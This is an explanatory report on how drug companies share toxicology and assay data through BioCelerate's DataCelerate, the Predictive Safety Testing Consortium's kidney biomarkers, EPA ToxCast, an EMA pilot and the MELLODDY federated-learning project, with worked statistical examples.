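In 2016 six drug companies agreed to pool records of treated animals without public money or academic partners. Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Shionogi called their consortium BioCelerate. They opened its database, DataCelerate, to members in the summer of 2018.

BioCelerate is a subsidiary of TransCelerate, a non-profit that ten drug companies formed in 2012 to make clinical trials faster and cheaper. BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* noted that the subsidiary was starting more slowly than its parent. BioCelerate's only project was to share toxicology data, whereas TransCelerate had begun with five projects.

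### Who hosts the pool and who pays

According to Pharmaceutical Business Review, BioCelerate chose Accenture, a consulting and technology company rather than a charity like Lhasa, to build and host its database. In *BioCelerate for Preclinical Collaboration* (Alsumidaie, 2016), TransCelerate's chief executive explains that the members keep control through a governing council of senior executives, such as heads of toxicology.

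The companies pay for everything. To take part, a company must join TransCelerate, which bases its dues on each company's research budget. All but associate members must also assign staff to joint projects. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Transcelerate Biopharma Inc* show that TransCelerate earned $37.4 million from its programmes in 2024. It had 18 members in 2025, so if all the money came from dues, the average was about $2 million per company. BioCelerate has separate funding, and BioCentury reported that it had not disclosed its fees.

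Members also had to contribute data. Michael Graziano, the Bristol Myers Squibb toxicologist who led the project, said each company had to share only one compound a year, or one set of studies on a compound (Alsumidaie, 2018, *New Data Sharing Platform—DataCelerate—Aims to Improve Clinical Development*). At that rate, seven companies would contribute 56 compounds in eight years, whereas the 13 eTOX companies contributed 1,947 in seven. Members may give more than the minimum, and the rule may have changed. TransCelerate's *What Is DataCelerate®?* now describes uploads as voluntary, although companies must still meet the conditions of the data-sharing agreement.

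The 2018 agreement also barred members from publishing the data or giving them to health authorities. This protects contributors, whose results a rival might otherwise use to raise doubts about their drugs. But it also stops a company from citing a rival's study when defending its own drug to the FDA, so the data are useful mainly for internal decisions.

Exceptions seem possible. *Data for: Cross study analyses of SEND data* accompanies joint work in which BioCelerate and the FDA used four data sets from the pool, with identifying details removed, to develop ways of comparing studies.

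### How many companies and studies

*DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development* (Ross, 2018) reported that five companies were using DataCelerate in August 2018. A month later, Graziano told Alsumidaie the number was 16. The higher number very likely includes companies that used the platform only for clinical data, which TransCelerate was adding at the time. These data came from over 130 studies and covered more than 85,000 patients, all of whom had received a placebo or the standard treatment.

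TransCelerate (2021) reports that BioCelerate has seven members, which seems to be the latest published count. TransCelerate does not appear to have published the number of toxicology studies in the database.

TransCelerate's annual report, *The Power of Forward* (2025), announces that use of DataCelerate more than doubled in a year. The figure appears under clinical data sharing, and the report gives no separate figure for toxicology, so the growth doesn't show that toxicologists are using the pool more. Companies may also find the clinical data easier to share, because patients on a placebo, like untreated rats, reveal little about a company's own drug.

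### Searching by target

In eTOX, toxicologists mostly searched for compounds with a similar chemical structure. In DataCelerate they can search by pharmacological class, a field that describes what a drug acts on. This suits the members' main question, whether a drug's toxicity is on-target or off-target.

Companies can choose whether to share a compound's structure. Graziano told Ross in 2018 that members were changing the agreement to let a company do so if it felt comfortable.

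If QX-7, the invented asthma drug, were in the pool, a rival working on the same receptor could find it and see each rat's kidney and blood results. A toxicologist whose molecule had the same unusual ring of atoms but a different target would probably miss it, unless the owner had added the structure. eTRANSAFE's partly hidden records concealed the target as well as the structure.

Members who search by target also learn that a rival is working on it. DataCelerate removes identifying details, but in a group of seven companies, members may be able to guess which rival it is.

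The founders had not settled how early in a drug's development to share its data. Graziano told Alsumidaie (2016), in *Pharma Sharing Tox Data*, that they all agreed to share studies of drugs already on the market. He hoped that companies would eventually share much earlier, once they had filed patents and the compound was public. A company choosing between early candidates would gain most from its rivals' recent studies, which those rivals also have the most reason to protect.

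### How a standard format makes sharing cheaper

To meet the FDA's SEND requirement, the founders had to do much of the preparation for sharing data anyway. Graziano pointed out in 2016 that the whole industry would soon be using the SEND format. Kahlbaugh, Houser and colleagues listed the requirement among BioCelerate's reasons for starting the project. The table compares the work needed to share an old report and a SEND file.

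| Step | Old paper or PDF report | SEND file |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the results | Someone copies the tables by hand | The company has already done this for the FDA |
| Reconcile the wording | Curators translate each pathologist's terms | The standard supplies many of the terms, but some still vary |
| Remove identifying details | Someone has to search the text | Software can do much of the work |
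| Find the toxicologists' conclusions | They are in the report | They are missing |
| Decide whether rivals may see the study | Scientists, lawyers and managers decide | Scientists, lawyers and managers decide |

The saving is largest for the step in the first row, which delayed eTOX in its early years. A company pays for the SEND file whether or not the file is shared, so sharing adds only the cost of preparing a copy.

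The obstacle in the last row stays the same, and it may be the more important one. The eTRANSAFE companies also had SEND files, but they still kept most of their early donations hidden from each other. DataCelerate's low minimum suggests its members too were limited more by secrecy than by the work of preparing files.

The requirement also makes data easier to share for compounds that got far enough to be submitted to the FDA. Companies need SEND files for the studies they submit, so a compound they dropped after a quick exploratory study may never have had one. DataCelerate also accepts PDFs, but these require much of the work that SEND saves. The pool may therefore be short of early failures.

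### The same form, filled in differently

SEND files from different laboratories do not always match. One laboratory may enter an animal's age in days and another in weeks, and two pathologists may choose different terms for the same change. In June 2019 the FDA and BioCelerate started a joint working group on methods and tools for analysing animal studies (Mulero, 2019, *FDA and BioCelerate Join Forces on Nonclinical Research*). The FDA had its own reason to help, since it later held more than 10,000 SEND data sets that it wanted to compare.

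This work produced sendigR, a free program that combines SEND files into a searchable database and translates their terms into a common vocabulary. In *sendigR*, Snyder, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested the translation on records of 873 control animals. Before translation, the label "cellularity, increased" (more cells than normal) applied to 6 animals' lungs and 21 animals' spleens. Afterwards it applied to 56 lungs and 24 spleens. The rate in the lung rose from 0.69% to 6.41%, so the change went from appearing less common in the lung than in the spleen to appearing more than twice as common there.

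Much of that increase depends on how broad a category the user wants. SEND already had an accepted term for extra alveolar macrophages (immune cells in the lung), and the researchers deliberately merged it into the broader label. The higher rate is right for someone looking for any kind of extra cells but would mislead someone looking for a particular kind. Companies that pool their data therefore have to agree on categories as well as spelling.

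Snyder and colleagues also used the FDA's control animals to judge an ambiguous result in a hypothetical one-month study. One of ten male rats on the high dose had liver necrosis, and none of the 30 other males did. About 2% of comparable control rats had the same damage. The researchers concluded that the drug, rather than chance, was probably responsible.

That conclusion is too strong. If each rat has a 2% chance of liver necrosis without the drug, the chance of at least one case among ten rats is

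1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A harmless drug would produce such a result in the high-dose group in about one of every five or six studies. Pathologists also examine dozens of organs, so an isolated case in one of them is common. In rats old enough for a six-month study, the background rate was about 8%, which raises the chance of such a result to 57%. The control records are still valuable because a toxicologist could not do this calculation without them.

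### What Shionogi learned from four studies

TransCelerate describes two cases in which members used the pool. In one, Shionogi searched for an enzyme it was targeting and found two studies of different compounds. Shionogi's own data brought the total to four studies, and all four showed damage to the adrenals, the hormone-producing glands above the kidneys. Its scientists took this as a sign of on-target toxicity.

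How strong a sign it is depends on how likely the other two compounds were to damage the adrenals for some other reason. Suppose Shionogi first thought on-target and off-target toxicity equally likely. If the target was the cause, both of the other compounds should have caused damage. If it was not, suppose each had a 20% chance of causing damage anyway, so the chance for both was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. After seeing damage from both, Shionogi should put the probability of on-target toxicity at

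1 / (1 + 0.04) ≈ 96%

Two studies are this informative only if the compounds had nothing in common except their target. Drugs for the same enzyme often have similar structures or block the same second enzyme. If the chance of both compounds causing off-target damage were 60% instead of 4%, the probability of on-target toxicity would be only 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%.

The BACE1 compounds that damaged animals' eyes show that this danger is real, because the damage came from their effect on a second enzyme. To rule out a similar explanation, Shionogi would have needed the compounds' structures, tests against other enzymes, or animals bred without the target.

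A small comparison can be more decisive when the other company's compound is harmless. If that compound had blocked the enzyme Shionogi was targeting just as strongly, at similar doses and for as long, without harming the adrenals, the target would be a much less likely cause, and the chemists would have good reason to try a different molecule. Graziano had described this use in his 2016 interview, with a company redesigning its compound because a rival had not seen the same toxicity.

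### What Bristol Myers Squibb learned from six

Bristol Myers Squibb compared data on one of its compounds with another company's studies on the same target. The six studies covered two animal species, and the team compared the doses, the amount of drug in the animals' bodies and the organs affected. The main organs affected were similar. Some of the damage seen under the microscope also overlapped, and the team thought it might represent different stages of the same lesion.

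This comparison was more detailed than Shionogi's, but it may have covered only two compounds. Four more studies of the same two compounds would have helped show that the damage was repeatable, but they would have added little evidence about whether the target caused it, since an off-target effect also repeats when a company retests the same compound.

The team reported greater confidence that patients might tolerate its compound. The animal results alone do not support that, because on-target toxicity would be a warning about every drug of that type. The confidence would make more sense if the other company's drug had already proved safe enough in people, but TransCelerate's account mentions no human results. Neither case includes a decision to stop, change or speed up a drug because of the comparison.

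### Evidence from the members

Both cases come from an article by a Bristol Myers Squibb toxicologist on TransCelerate's website, and the interviews about the pool are mostly with Graziano, who worked for the same company. The two knew the database well, but they also wanted more companies to join. TransCelerate lists lower costs and the use of fewer animals among the benefits, but doesn't say how much money or how many animals the pool has saved.

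It would help to know how often a search finds nothing. With seven companies and a minimum of one compound a year, that may be common. Accenture's platform could presumably count these searches, and publishing the total would not reveal anyone's compounds.

The FDA can make much larger comparisons. Page (2019), *BioCelerate Assessment of SEND-Enabled Cross-Study Analysis*, records a workshop where FDA scientists described a search covering more than 100 applications to test drugs of a single class in people. They wanted to know whether animal studies could predict a serious side effect seen in trials of several of the drugs. TransCelerate acknowledges that regulators tend to have a better view of the data than any one company does. But companies submit their studies to the FDA in confidence, so the agency cannot simply share them with rival companies.

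## Sharing with regulators and public agencies: the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium and ToxCast

Companies in eTOX and DataCelerate shared data with rivals and received rivals' data in return. Public bodies can offer other rewards. A regulator can agree to accept a new safety test, and a research agency can run experiments on a company's compounds at its own expense.

### A consortium for testing safety tests

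Toxicologists have long checked for kidney damage by measuring two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea nitrogen, but neither reveals early damage well. A company that develops a better test gains little if regulators don't trust the results. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* explains that companies used different methods, which nobody had checked independently, so regulators could not tell which to prefer.

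The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a non-profit founded in 2005 in response to an FDA programme for modernising drug development. In its Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), drug companies share their safety tests and check each other's, with advice from American, European and Japanese regulators. Most of the tests measure biomarkers, substances in blood or urine whose levels change when an organ is injured.

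The members want regulators to "qualify" a biomarker, that is, accept it for a stated purpose. At a 2010 workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, C-Path's president, Raymond Woosley, said companies were willing to share because drug development takes so long. Their employees met regularly, on top of their normal jobs, to agree on what data each company would need to collect for qualification.

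From the start, the consortium let members patent testing methods that came out of the collaboration but required them to give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). SEMATECH, an earlier consortium of American chip makers, similarly required members to share patented inventions with each other royalty-free. Without such a rule, a company could help get a test accepted and then find that a rival controlled it.

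Merck and Novartis led the first project. Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer helped pay for a later project on human kidneys, according to C-Path's *FDA accepts qualification plan for urine biomarker panel*.

### The seven kidney markers

The consortium considered 22 kidney biomarkers and found enough data to propose seven, all measured in urine. Its evidence came from 43 rat studies lasting up to about three weeks. Novartis contributed 19, Merck 20 and the FDA four, according to EMA's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009).

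*Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) gives the FDA's assessment. The table shows who measured each marker in the submitted studies and how the marker compared with the two blood tests.

| Marker | Measured by | Comparison with the blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1) | Novartis, Merck, FDA | Better than both |
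| Albumin | Merck | Better than both |
| Clusterin | Novartis | Better than both for damage to the tubules |
| Cystatin C | Novartis | Better than both for damage to the filters |
| β2-microglobulin | Novartis | Better than both for damage to the filters |
| Total protein | Novartis | Better than creatinine, but not urea nitrogen, for damage to the filters |
| Trefoil factor 3 | Merck | Better than neither, but added information |

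The kidney's filters, or glomeruli, strain the blood, and the tubules then reabsorb useful substances from the fluid. The researchers used microscope slides of the rats' kidneys to decide which animals were injured. They scored each marker by the area under a curve that plots its rate of true positives against its rate of false positives.

This area is the probability that the marker is higher in a randomly chosen injured rat than in a randomly chosen uninjured one, so a useless marker scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For damage to the tubules in Novartis's rats, creatinine scored 0.72, urea nitrogen 0.75, clusterin 0.85 and KIM-1 0.89. Ranking by creatinine would therefore put the two rats in the wrong order 28% of the time, compared with 11% for KIM-1.

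The difference was larger for damage to the kidney's filters. Creatinine scored 0.55, barely better than chance, and urea nitrogen scored 0.74. Total protein, β2-microglobulin and cystatin C scored between 0.86 and 0.90. But only 41 of the 739 rats had this kind of damage.

KIM-1 and clusterin had the greatest advantage over the blood tests in detecting dead or degenerating cells. When Novartis counted any change in the tubules as damage, the two markers were only slightly better than the blood tests.

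The number of compounds is a bigger limitation than the number of rats. Novartis's 739 rats came from studies of eight compounds that harm the kidneys and two that don't. Rats given the same drug tend to have the same kind of injury, so testing a hundred more would do little to show how a marker responds to a different drug. The three sets of studies had only two harmful compounds in common, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin, and no harmless ones.

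The companies also cross-checked each other's results less than the consortium's purpose suggests. Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* describes how Merck and Novartis identified and tested the markers, then shared their findings with the other members for further study. But in the evidence that went to the regulators, KIM-1 was the only marker that more than one company had measured. For the other six, the regulators had to rely on rat data from one company.

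### How the regulators examined the evidence

The consortium made one application to both agencies and met them jointly. It sent its first documents in June 2007 and had sent eight supplements by November. The reviewers wanted results for individual animals as well as summaries, and the companies supplied these in spreadsheets that the FDA kept under restricted access. The companies also sent images of the microscope slides and reports on how accurate the laboratory methods were and whether substances such as haemoglobin interfered with them.

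Merck and Novartis had to agree on how to describe kidney damage before they could combine their evidence. They used a common list of terms and graded each injury from 0 to 5. The FDA's laboratory did not rescore three of its four studies in time, so its grades did not mean the same thing as the companies' grades. The reviewers recommended a standard data format for future applications, years before the FDA made one, SEND, compulsory.

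Blank and colleagues also criticised the studies themselves. Pathologists had looked at one section of one kidney from each rat and could have missed damage elsewhere. The reviewers wanted future pathologists to work blinded, without knowing which rats had received the drug or had high marker levels. A pathologist who knows may look harder for damage in those rats, which makes the marker seem more accurate than it is.

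Only two studies followed rats after dosing stopped, so the companies could not show that the markers fell as the kidneys healed. Doctors would need this evidence before using a marker to decide whether a volunteer can safely stay in a trial.

The agencies accepted all seven markers despite these problems, but only for a narrow purpose. Companies may use them alongside the blood tests and microscope slides to detect sudden kidney injury caused by a drug in rat studies, but they don't have to. The agencies would decide case by case whether the markers could be used in human trials. EMA's committee adopted its conclusions in April 2008, and both agencies completed their final documents in January 2009.

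The FDA was judging an application that included four of its own studies, which is awkward. But those studies concerned only KIM-1, and that marker already had evidence from both companies.

### Why this evidence was easier to share

The consortium was testing the markers, so it could use compounds whose effects on the kidney were already known. Cisplatin and gentamicin are established drugs, and the FDA's laboratory also used mercuric chloride, a well-known poison. Rivals learned nothing about Merck's or Novartis's current projects from rat data on cisplatin. At least one compound was probably proprietary, since a Merck antibiotic appears in the review only as "carbapenem A".

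The owner of QX-7, the hypothetical asthma drug that damages rats' kidneys, could therefore help qualify KIM-1 without mentioning QX-7. Once regulators had accepted KIM-1, the owner could measure it in its own rats and perhaps find the lowest harmful dose more reliably. But a rival would learn nothing from this work about whether a molecule similar to QX-7 was dangerous. To find that out, the rival would need the kind of data that eTOX collected.

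Known poisons are not always enough to test a marker, so in later research on pancreatic injury, members also used their own drug candidates. According to C-Path, members have shared more than 90 animal and laboratory studies and more than ten clinical studies to support their applications.

### Ten years from rats to people

In 2018 the FDA qualified a set of six urine markers of kidney damage for early trials in healthy volunteers. C-Path's consortium had worked on the set with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that supports American public medical research. KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C came from the original seven, and the other three were new. The FDA accepted a combined score for judging whether a drug is harming the kidneys in a group of volunteers on the same dose, but not for monitoring any one person.

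The process can be slow. The partners submitted a plan for another use of the urine markers in September 2022, and the FDA did not accept it until December 2024. Acceptance only allowed them to prepare the full application.

The FDA's 2018 qualification decision lets drug developers use the combined score for its accepted purpose without submitting the evidence again. But it applies to developers in general, so a company that contributed nothing can benefit too. Members have some advantages, including early experience with the tests, a say in which ones to develop, and guaranteed access to methods that another member patents. These may or may not be enough to stop companies from leaving the work to others.

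C-Path (2026) reports that the number of registered trials naming the kidney markers in advance as safety measures has grown since 2018. It also describes cases of companies using the markers to choose doses or decide whether to continue with a drug. Consortium members wrote the underlying paper and chose the cases, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the markers help. The growth in the number of trials is better evidence that companies value them.

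The FDA has also qualified a liver marker, glutamate dehydrogenase. The usual liver marker, ALT, can also rise when muscle is damaged, so it is hard to interpret in people with diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Glutamate dehydrogenase comes mainly from the liver, so it can help doctors tell liver damage from muscle damage. For several other markers, the regulators have issued only letters of support to encourage companies to collect more data.

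C-Path also acts as a broker for data. In PredicTOX, an FDA project on heart damage from a class of cancer drugs, it manages dealings between companies, regulators and the public, according to Sarntivijai and colleagues. C-Path is closer to the regulator than Lhasa is, because the FDA and its parent department provide 56% of its funding, or about $23.7 million. That probably helps it understand what regulators want, but a company with embarrassing results might prefer a broker that didn't depend on regulators for money.

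### Failed drugs for ToxCast

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the compounds themselves for its ToxCast programme, which began in 2007. ToxCast uses robots to run chemicals through hundreds of quick tests on cells and proteins. The agency hopes to use the results to predict which chemicals are likely to be toxic, so it can study those first.

To check the predictions, the EPA needs chemicals whose toxicity is already known. It began mostly with pesticides, because their makers have to test them thoroughly in animals. Failed drugs offered evidence from people who had taken known doses, and such evidence is rare for pesticides.

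Six companies, Astellas, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Pfizer, Roche and Sanofi, donated about 135 failed drugs for the second phase of ToxCast. Pfizer joined in 2009 and supplied 52 of them, along with animal and human data. At the end of 2013, the EPA published screening results for about 1,800 chemicals, including the donated drugs. These results came only from the agency's own tests, so researchers who wanted to compare them with the harm seen in animals or patients also needed the donors' data.

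The clearest results concern Pfizer's compounds. In 2014 Falgun Shah and Nigel Greene, two of the company's scientists, compared them with the rest of the collection across 486 tests. The drugs differed from environmental chemicals in structure and in how they behaved in the tests. A rule for recognising toxic pesticides might therefore fail on drugs, so they advised checking it on the donated compounds first. They also discovered that some of Pfizer's compounds acted on nuclear receptors (proteins that switch genes on and off), which the company had not known.

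That was useful to Pfizer, but it does not show that the tests could have predicted why the drugs failed. In 2012 Russell Thomas and colleagues tried dozens of statistical methods on the first-phase chemicals and concluded that the tests were of limited use for predicting toxicity in animals. Drug data could improve such predictions, but the 135 compounds failed for many different reasons, so they provide only a few examples of each kind of harm.

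A company that donated compounds to ToxCast mainly gained free screening, and it also contributed to public science. Anyone, including a rival, could look up a donated compound's results, so a company would sensibly give ToxCast only compounds that no longer mattered to its plans. The compounds in eTOX's public sample, by contrast, were anonymous.

Regulatory acceptance of a test is a stronger reward than free screening of a failed drug. A qualified kidney marker can help a company with every drug it develops later, while the screening mostly explains a past failure. But regulators can offer this acceptance only for tests, so they have no similar reward for a company that reveals that a particular molecule damaged the liver.

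### A European offer with few takers

Europe's medicines regulator has had trouble persuading companies to show it their newer tests. These include computer models and organoids, tiny pieces of organ-like tissue grown in the laboratory. Companies use them routinely in early research, but regulators seldom see the results.

EMA had already tried an arrangement called the safe harbour. A company applying to sell a drug could include data from a new method next to the standard studies, so that regulators could learn about the method. EMA's *Information about the Voluntary Data Submission pilot* (2026) reports "little to no uptake". *Reframing the voluntary data submission to foster regulatory acceptance of NAMs* (Ponzano, 2025), a presentation by an EMA official, states that the agency had seen no such data.

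One reason was that companies feared negative decisions, as they told European regulators, according to Pink Sheet's *EU Regulators Push For Better Support For Sponsors*. A company whose animal studies look clean has little to gain from adding a liver test that raises doubts. Ponzano gives a second reason, that a method may be out of date by the time a company applies to sell the drug. The new tests were also optional.

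In September 2026 EMA launched a pilot that separates the data from the drug application. In *New approach methodologies to replace and reduce animal testing*, EMA promises that companies can submit results without worrying that the assessment will delay or harm a drug's authorisation. Universities, contract laboratories and other developers can also take part. Applications to the pilot should remain open until September 2027.

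The pilot covers four areas:

- biological drugs for which no animal species is fully suitable
- harm to reproduction and to the developing fetus
- effects on vital functions such as heartbeat and breathing
- liver damage

Suppose a company has a test that uses lab-grown liver tissue. It first sends a short application, and EMA checks that the test fits one of the four areas. If it does, the company prepares a briefing package that explains what the test measures, how that relates to liver damage in people, and when the test should and should not be used. The package also describes how the company checked the test, for example by trying it on drugs of known toxicity or comparing its results with those from animals. EMA asks for the full study reports only if it needs them to interpret the evidence.

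If the company used the test on one of its own drugs, it should also describe the drug. When it cannot disclose everything, EMA suggests giving the drug's class, target, mechanism and intended disease, as applicable. The eTRANSAFE companies hid some of these details from each other. Sharing them with EMA is less risky, because EMA does not develop drugs and will see much more if the company ever applies to sell the drug.

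Experts from Europe's national regulators review the package and give the company individual feedback on how ready the test is, whether the data are adequate, and what to do next, such as applying for formal qualification. The feedback is informal and does not bind EMA, so even a very favourable review does not guarantee that the agency will accept the test later.

EMA promises to use the data only for the pilot. It stores them on a secure system open to the expert group and its own staff, and it will respect commercial secrets when it publishes the lessons from the pilot. Companies will therefore see general conclusions, and perhaps clearer criteria for accepting new tests, but not each other's evidence.

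The weak point is that the experts come from the same network that assesses new medicines. An expert who learns in the pilot that a liver test flagged a company's drug may remember it when the company applies for approval. EMA's information document rules out using the data for other purposes, but it does not bar the pilot's experts from later assessing the same drug. A cautious company could avoid the problem by submitting results only on old or well-known compounds, as the PSTC's members largely did with the kidney markers.

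If companies do submit data, it will be hard to tell how much the promise influenced them, because the pilot also lets them submit earlier, specifies which kinds of data the agency wants, and offers them advice in return.

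## MELLODDY: training a joint model without sharing the data

### Trading rules in place of molecules

Companies can also share what they have learned from their compounds without revealing the compounds. One way is to use matched molecular pairs, which are two molecules that differ by a single small change, such as a chlorine atom in place of a hydrogen. Chemists have compared such pairs for more than 40 years, according to *Matched Molecular Pair Analysis in Short* (Tyrchan and Evertsson, 2016). Software can now compare them across large collections and for several properties at once (*Data-Driven Derivation of Molecular Substructures That Enhance Drug Activity in Gram-Negative Bacteria*).

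Suppose one company has 40 pairs in which the chlorine atom slowed a molecule's breakdown in liver cells by 30% on average, and another has 60 pairs with an average of 20%. Together they can conclude from 100 pairs that the change slows breakdown by about 24%, without revealing any molecules. *BIGCHEM*, a review of large data sets in chemistry, reports that AstraZeneca and Roche started a consortium on matched pairs through MedChemica, a British software firm, to improve the safety of their compounds and the way the body handles them.

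Such a rule helps a chemist fix a molecule they already have, but it can't predict whether an unfamiliar type of molecule will be harmful. The average can also hide large differences, because the effect of a chlorine atom depends on the rest of the molecule. A rule based on only two or three pairs might also reveal something about the project they came from.

### Ten companies and 40,000 laboratory tests

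MELLODDY, an IMI project that ran from 2019 to 2022, aimed to share much more than rules about single changes. Ten drug companies, at least seven of which had been in eTOX, together trained a neural network, a program whose predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They used federated learning, in which each company keeps its own data and shares only adjustments to the weights.

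Unlike the eTOX data, the MELLODDY data included no animal studies. They came from laboratory tests, called assays, on small molecules. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, count about 100 million measurements of 20 million compounds in more than 40,000 assays. The companies added about 2 billion results from quicker screening tests, which they used to train the models but not to evaluate them. Even so, they had measured far less than 1% of the possible combinations of compound and assay.

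Each company used the same software to turn its chemical structures into fingerprints, the kind of number list the eTOX partners had studied as a way to mask structures. The software also replaced assay names with column numbers, and only the company that owned the data knew which assay each number stood for. Chemists can sometimes work out a molecule's structure from its fingerprint, but in MELLODDY the fingerprints stayed in the owner's cloud account.

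### One training round

The network had two parts. A shared body turned a molecule's fingerprint into a general description, and each company had a private output layer that turned the description into predictions for its own assays. For company *p*, in the simplest version,

description = σ(W × fingerprint)

prediction = Vₚ × description

W stands for the shared weights, Vₚ for the company's private weights, and σ for a simple nonlinear function that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. The companies did not need a common list of assays, because a good general description of a molecule helps predict the results of many different assays.

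A training round went like this:

1. Each company ran a batch of its own compounds through the network and compared the predictions with its measurements.
2. It calculated how to adjust each weight to reduce its errors.
3. It adjusted its private output layer and told nobody.
4. It encrypted its adjustments to the shared body and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up the ten messages and returned the total, which it could not read.
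6. The companies decrypted the total and all made the same change to the shared body.

For each shared weight, the change follows the formula

new W = old W − η × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₁₀g₁₀)

Here gₚ is company *p*'s gradient, which measures how quickly its errors grow as W increases. The factor wₚ sets the company's influence, and η sets the step size. By default the partners weighted every measurement equally, so a company with more data had more influence.

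Suppose two companies, A and B, train a model with a single weight of 0.500 and a step size of 0.1, and A has three quarters of the data. The companies use two masks to hide their numbers. A adds 7.31 to its number and B subtracts 7.31 from its own, so this mask cancels in the total. Both also add 2.40, which the server does not know.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 | −0.20 | |
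| Gradient × share of the data | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| With the cancelling mask | 7.61 | −7.36 | 0.25 |
| With the common mask, as sent | 10.01 | −4.96 | 5.05 |

The server returns 5.05. The companies subtract 2.40 twice to get 0.25, so the new weight is 0.500 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. B alone would have raised the weight, but A's larger share of the data outweighed it.

With two companies, the masks don't protect either from the other, because A can subtract its own 0.30 from the sum of 0.25 and find B's −0.05. With ten companies, A learns only the sum of the other nine values.

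At the end, each company had the shared body and its own output layer, so it could make predictions only for its own assays. The platform would also have allowed companies to share an output layer for tests that several of them buy from contract laboratories, such as safety panels.

Instead of showing their structures to a broker, as eTOX's members had to, MELLODDY's members had to trust the software. An outside firm audited it, each company's security experts reviewed the findings and the code, and at least three companies had to check every later change. No outsider could log in to a company's account to fix a fault, and one member's mistake could mean extra work for all the others. Computing for the final year's training cost about $1.2 million.

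### How much the predictions improved

The partners compared the joint model with models that each company had trained on its own data alone. They trained both kinds on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. They kept chemically similar compounds on the same side of the split, because a model can too easily score well on near copies of molecules from its training. This was awkward to arrange. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the partners could not simply compare their collections, because companies treat even the similarity between their compounds and a rival's as confidential.

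All ten companies got better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% for classifying compounds as active or inactive, and 2% for estimating the strength of an effect. These percentages are the share of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score that the joint model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' own models at 0.6 to 0.8 for classification and 0.3 to 0.4 for strength, where 1 is perfect. A model in the middle of each range would have improved as follows.

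| Task and score | Own data only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.712 |
| Strength of the effect (R²) | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.363 |

Some companies gained more than this. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who had worked under the project's leader, gives maximum gains of 12.5% and 4.8%, which would raise the two scores in the table to about 0.74 and 0.38.

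The joint models could also give a definite answer for more compounds. The partners measured this with conformal efficiency, the share of compounds that a model can label as active or inactive at a chosen confidence level. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical gain of 10%, the 2026 review 12%, and the blog post 5.5%, perhaps from an earlier run. According to the blog post, most of the new labels were "inactive". Such labels are a modest help to a chemist looking for a drug, but they are more useful in safety tests, where the chemist hopes the compound is inactive.

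The gains depended on the type of assay. In *MELLODDY*, Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2022) report markedly larger improvements for pharmacokinetic assays, which concern how the body handles a drug, and for safety panels, which test whether a compound acts on proteins known to cause side effects. They also found that adding more data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns.

Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix* attributes the larger gains to companies measuring similar things in these assays. For example, most companies need to know whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel that helps control the heartbeat, while tests on a drug's intended target differ from project to project. Apheris sells federated learning, but the article's author led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY.

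This is encouraging for toxicity prediction, but a safety panel measures only whether a compound acts on certain proteins. MELLODDY did not test whether a jointly trained model could predict kidney damage in rats.

### Whether large contributors gained less

Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist quoted in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), said that companies that contributed a lot of data to MELLODDY got little out of it, while those that contributed little got more. But *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a review from the same year, concludes that even large contributors benefited. Both can be right, because a company with millions of its own measurements may benefit, but less than a smaller company does.

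Encryption hid each company's adjustments, which made it hard to work out who had helped whom. The standard way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which averages how much a company improves the model when it joins each possible group of the others. Ten companies can form 1,023 groups. One of MELLODDY's quicker training runs took about 34 hours, so training a model for every group, one after another, would take roughly four years.

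### Whether a rival could detect a compound

Suppose a rival has independently designed QX-7, the invented asthma drug, and wants to know whether another company has already tested it. The rival could try a membership inference attack, examining a model, or an update to it, for signs that QX-7 was in the training data. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, adapted several attacks to MELLODDY's kind of training. Membership inference was more than 90% accurate against a single company's update, so the scheme would have been unsafe without encrypted summing.

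Suppose the attack is right 90% of the time, both for molecules in the data and for molecules outside it. A rival who tries 1,000 molecules, of which 10 are in the data, will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99. The attack is therefore poor at searching blindly, but it can confirm a rival's existing suspicion that someone else is studying a particular molecule.

Encrypted summing prevents anyone from attacking a single company's update, but a member can still attack the total to learn whether any company used a particular molecule. A successful attack doesn't reveal which company used it. But if a company leaves and the signs of the molecule disappear from the total, the member could infer that the departing company had used it. MELLODDY therefore needed all ten companies in every round, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups.

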